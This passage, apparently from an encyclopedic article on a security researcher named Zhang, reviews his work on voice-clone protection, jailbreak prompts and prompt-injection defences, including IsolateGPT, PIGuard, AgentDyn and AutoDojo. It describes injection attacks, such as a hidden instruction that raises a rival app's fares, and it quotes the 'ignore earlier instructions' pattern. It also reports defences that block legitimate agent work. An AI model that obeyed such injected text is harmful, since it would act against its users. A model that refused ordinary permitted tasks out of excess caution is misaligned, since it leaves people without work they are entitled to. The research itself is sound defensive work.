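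Zhao's argument is strongest for crimes of opportunity. A scammer who gets a bad clone from one recording may move on to another person, but someone who wants to impersonate a particular executive has good reason to keep trying. The argument also depends on how much work it takes to remove the protection. That has become easier since Zhao made the argument, because Fan and colleagues have published their code and attackers no longer need to invent a cleaning method. Attack tools also keep improving after a speaker publishes a protected recording, while the recording stays the same.

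Another argument for prevention is that detection often comes too late. Siwei Lyu, who studies AI security at the University at Buffalo, told Michigan Public that a fake can do damage even if it is online for only a few minutes before someone identifies it. Rupal Patel of Northeastern University, who is also a vice president at the AI company Veritone, raised the concern that if speakers restricted every use of their voices, developers would not have the large collections of good recordings they need to build synthetic voices for people who have lost their own.

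In the same report, on 13 November 2023, Zhang acknowledged that AntiFake cannot help people whose voices are already widely available online, because attackers can use the old recordings. "All defenses have limitations, right?" he said. AntiFake is therefore much less useful to actors, politicians and broadcasters, who are obvious targets for impersonation. Others may have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they do not control every recording that friends or employers post, and one unprotected clip of a few seconds may be enough to clone a voice.

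### Public statements on AI

Most of Zhang's public statements about AI come from interviews about voice cloning. In the November 2023 report, he said that he expected generative AI to change the world, but that when people misuse it, "there has to be a way to build up a layer of defense". That description fits AntiFake, which he and his co-authors presented as an addition to deepfake detection.

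In *Defending your voice against deepfakes*, Ballard quotes him that month as saying that he did not know what would come next in voice technology, but expected that using attackers' techniques against them would remain effective. He said AI was still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, though the engineering details might have to change. Later evidence is mixed. Xu's results show that perturbations can still mislead new cloning models, but the De-AntiFake study found that attackers can often remove them first.

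On 4 June 2024, St. Louis Public Radio asked Zhang about public anxiety over AI, including its possible use in election campaigns. "I share that fear," he said, but he thought it was more important to consider "how we can ride the wave of AI" to improve productivity and quality of life. He compared AI to a partner who can work around the clock and won't complain.

Zhang's most speculative remarks are in Greenbaum's spring 2026 profile. He said, without giving a timeframe, that people may one day learn a skill directly from the internet through a brain-computer interface. "Imagine transferring the ability to paint straight into your mind," he said. Greenbaum uses this to illustrate how closely people and computers could become connected, and why the security of such systems will matter more.

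Zhang does not appear to have made any public statement about AI regulation or the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.

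## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

Jailbreak prompts, unlike AntiFake's perturbations, can be ordinary sentences, so an attacker needs no special software to write them. Zhang and his colleagues have studied how people write such prompts and, in several other papers, have built and tested defences against prompt injection.

### Jailbreak prompts

In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues measured how well jailbreak prompts worked and watched people create them. Zhiyuan Yu was the first author of this award-winning study, and Zhang was the last of six, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

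The team collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat groups and code repositories. They also wrote 161 questions that broke OpenAI's usage policies, on subjects such as malware, hate speech and misinformation. They tested combinations of the two on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and recorded five answers to each because a model can respond differently to the same input. Two trained annotators scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response, and a third settled disagreements.

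The researchers calculated the success rate as the share of answers that scored above 0. This measure is generous because it counts answers that give an attacker nothing useful, as long as the model did not refuse. The average rate for the five broad types of prompt ranged from 20% to 29%, but four individual prompts averaged more than 50% across the three models. GPT-4 resisted the prompts better than the other two models.

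In the second part of the study, 92 people who had used ChatGPT before tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as more expert, and half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help. The main finding was that people often succeeded whatever their expertise. The self-rated experts tended to get more detailed answers and succeed more often, while some novices failed every time. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Because the participants judged their own expertise, the study is weaker evidence of how much skill matters than of amateurs' ability to write jailbreak prompts.

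The team also built a prototype that automatically revised prompts and turned 729 of 766 failed attempts from the user study into successful ones. All of these attempts used the same fake news request on GPT-3.5, so the result may not hold for other requests or stronger models.

The three models are now several generations old. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work published that year by Milad Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers with ample computing power and full knowledge of a defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many defences that researchers had published. That figure applies to those defences and does not show how often jailbreak prompts work on the newest models.

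### IsolateGPT

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, but in prompt injection the user is usually the victim of someone else's hidden instruction. That instruction may be to do something normally harmless, such as forwarding a file, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests is only a partial defence against prompt injection.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) is designed to limit the damage from attacks by changing the system around the model. Like a trusted execution environment, it keeps programs apart so that a bad one cannot easily interfere with the rest. Zhang was the fourth of five authors, with Yuhao Wu first and Umar Iqbal last. They presented the work at a security conference in 2025.

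Assistants such as ChatGPT can use other companies' apps, for instance to read email or book a flight. Each app comes with a written description of what it does and how to use it. The model normally reads the descriptions and data of all the apps in one shared memory, so text from one app can change how the model treats another. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with two ride-hailing apps, one of which caused the model to add $10 to the other's fares.

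IsolateGPT separates the apps. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report that is stored on a cloud drive:

1. The request goes to a central component called the hub. A language model in the hub plans which apps the task needs, in this case email and cloud storage.
2. The hub starts the email app in its own isolated environment, called a spoke, which has a separate language model and memory. With the user's permission, the hub passes on the request and the data that the app needs.
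3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. It cannot contact the storage app directly, or even find out whether the user has one, so its spoke asks the hub for help with that function.
4. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request. The spoke fills it in, and the hub forwards it to the storage app's spoke if the user agrees. The system drops requests that do not fit the format.
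5. The file comes back by the same route, again with the user's consent. The user must also approve the finished email, because nobody can take it back once the app has sent it.

Ordinary programs, not language models, pass the messages between the hub and the spokes, so an attacker cannot use prompt injection to make these programs break the rules. However, some messages have to contain free text, which could hide an injection. The hub therefore compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user if the request was not in the plan.

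The researchers ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, each with a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user ignored the warning. Wu and colleagues did not measure what users decided, and people who see many permission requests may approve them without reading. IsolateGPT is also not designed to stop attacks within a single app. A malicious email could still mislead the email app's model, but isolation should keep the attack from reaching files in the storage app unless the user allows it.

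IsolateGPT was as accurate as the ordinary system on test tasks that used apps. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of queries, but queries that needed several apps took about twice as long. Their average response time rose from 30 to 65 seconds when the apps worked separately, and from 25 to 49 seconds when they exchanged data. The researchers granted every permission automatically in these tests, so a real user would wait longer. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost about 1.85 times as much to run.

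### PIGuard and over-defence

A detector can spare the user some of these decisions by checking text before the agent's main model reads it. PIGuard is a small language model that labels text as harmless or as an injection. Hao Li of Washington University and Xiaogeng Liu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison first released it as *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). Zhang and Chaowei Xiao are listed third and fourth on the conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

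They mainly addressed over-defence, in which a detector flags harmless text because it contains suspicious words. Many injections tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a detector trained on them may learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of attack. ProtectAIv2, a leading detector at the time, gave the word so much weight that it flagged "Can I ignore this warning", a question a programmer might ask about a message in their code, as an injection.

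Li and Liu looked for such biases by giving their own detector every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any that the detector flagged revealed a bias. If it flagged "ignore", for instance, they would add harmless sentences containing that word to the training data. They generated 1,000 such sentences and retrained the detector from scratch.

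They also wrote a test called NotInject to measure over-defence. It has 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three suspicious words. The table, which lists PIGuard under its earlier name, shows how often it and four other systems classified different kinds of text correctly.

| System | Attacks | Ordinary harmless text | Harmless text with suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
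| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| InjecGuard (PIGuard) | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged almost every harmless sentence in NotInject. PIGuard came close to GPT-4o on all three measures and took about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with nearly 8 seconds for GPT-4o. PIGuard still missed more than a fifth of the attacks. The 2024 paper reports a 30.8% improvement over ProtectAIv2, the best open detector. This is a relative gain, based on average accuracy of 83.5% for PIGuard and 63.8% for ProtectAIv2, a difference of about 20 percentage points. The published version reports a gain of 30.4%.

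The NotInject result may overstate PIGuard's performance. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, with similar instructions, to write both the test sentences and the extra training sentences, so the detector was trained on much the same kind of text. Other defences have not solved the problem either. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single trigger word could raise wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

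### AgentDyn

NotInject contains isolated sentences, but an agent has to complete a whole task using material from many sources. Some of that material contains instructions the agent should follow. For example, a checkout page may tell customers to log in first, and an agent that ignores this cannot buy anything.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests built around such cases. Hao Li was again first author, and Zhang was fourth of six. The researchers argued that earlier tests made defences look more practical than they were. In AgentDojo, a widely used set, only 6 of 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan in response to what it found. A defence could therefore do well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction it came across along the way.

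AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Each of the 28 attacker goals is paired with the 20 tasks in its setting, for a total of 560 attack cases.

The researchers tested ten defences. The table shows results for eight of them, with an undefended agent for comparison. All used GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a language model.

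| Defence | Approach | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Detects injections | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
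| CaMeL | Fixes the steps at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then checks changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, and the results were the same with the three other models the researchers tried. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a lamp, and the shop's website asks for a code that it has just emailed. The agent needs to open the mailbox, but the program has no step for doing so. Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan, so CaMeL could not finish any of them. The injected instructions failed too, because they also called for steps outside the program.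 An agent that did nothing would get the same scores. On AgentDojo, where agents can plan most tasks in advance, CaMeL had completed many more tasks while maintaining strong security.

PIGuard's result is more surprising because it was designed to reduce over-defence. NotInject tests whether a detector can tell an attack from a harmless sentence that uses similar words. In AgentDyn, the harmless text may be a real instruction, and whether the agent should follow it depends on where it appears and what the user wants. A request to log in is normal on a checkout page but suspicious in a customer review. A detector that sees only the text has little basis for telling the two requests apart.

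DRIFT and Meta SecAlign balanced security and task completion better. DRIFT, an earlier defence from Hao Li, Zhang, Xiao and others, let fewer than 1% of attacks succeed but completed only a little over half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Meta SecAlign completed about as many tasks as undefended GPT-4o and let through fewer attacks, but it uses a different underlying model, so a direct comparison is difficult.

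AgentDyn did not test IsolateGPT, and its set-up would be a poor fit for that system. IsolateGPT relies on user confirmations for much of its security, but Li and colleagues instructed agents to finish without asking for them because the agents often stopped to do so. The researchers also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They used one standard form of injection, which the developers of newer models had probably included in training, and they were mainly interested in whether defended agents could still do useful work.

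### AutoDojo

AutoDojo tests defences against prompt injections that adapt to the defence. The simulated attacker cannot see inside the agent and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. Fixed attacks are easier to defend against, as AntiFake's later history also suggests. Xinhang Ma of Washington University was the first of six authors, Zhang was fifth, and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik was last. Xiao and Zhiyuan Yu were also authors.

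Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models, using tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In the main results, on AgentDojo's tasks, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. With DataFilter, which removes suspected injections from text, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adaptive ones. With DRIFT, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

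PIGuard also cut the number of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, depending on the model, even with no attack under way. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most secure defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Progent and a newer defence called ROPE did better on these tasks. Neither lowered the completion rate by more than 7 percentage points, and adaptive attacks on Progent succeeded 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Progent lowered completion more on AgentDyn, where it had difficulty giving agents the right permissions on longer tasks with more tools. ROPE allows a sensitive action only if details such as the recipient of a payment can be traced to the user. Ma, Zhang, Xiao and Vorobeychik are among its designers, so an independent test would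 be useful.

Some of the security measured in such tests comes from the model itself, not the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have appeared highly effective.

The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify an action, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, from those that leave the action to outside material, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when the user left the action open. An attacker can add an item to a to-do list without writing anything that looks like an injection. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, in part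 by blocking actions the user had not clearly asked for. This can also block legitimate work, since people often use agents to avoid spelling out every step.

Other researchers have started to use AgentDyn. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to test whether a guard that checks an agent's actions can keep it safe without preventing useful work. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AgentDyn, AgentDojo and ten sets of language tasks to study attacks that leave most of a correct answer in place, such as an injection that changes only the starting time in a workshop announcement. When attackers had three attempts, these attacks made Meta SecAlign give incorrect answers in 36.7% of cases on the language tasks, compared with 3.2% for attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal. Meta SecAlign's good balance on AgentDyn may therefore depend partly on the attacks being easy to recognise.
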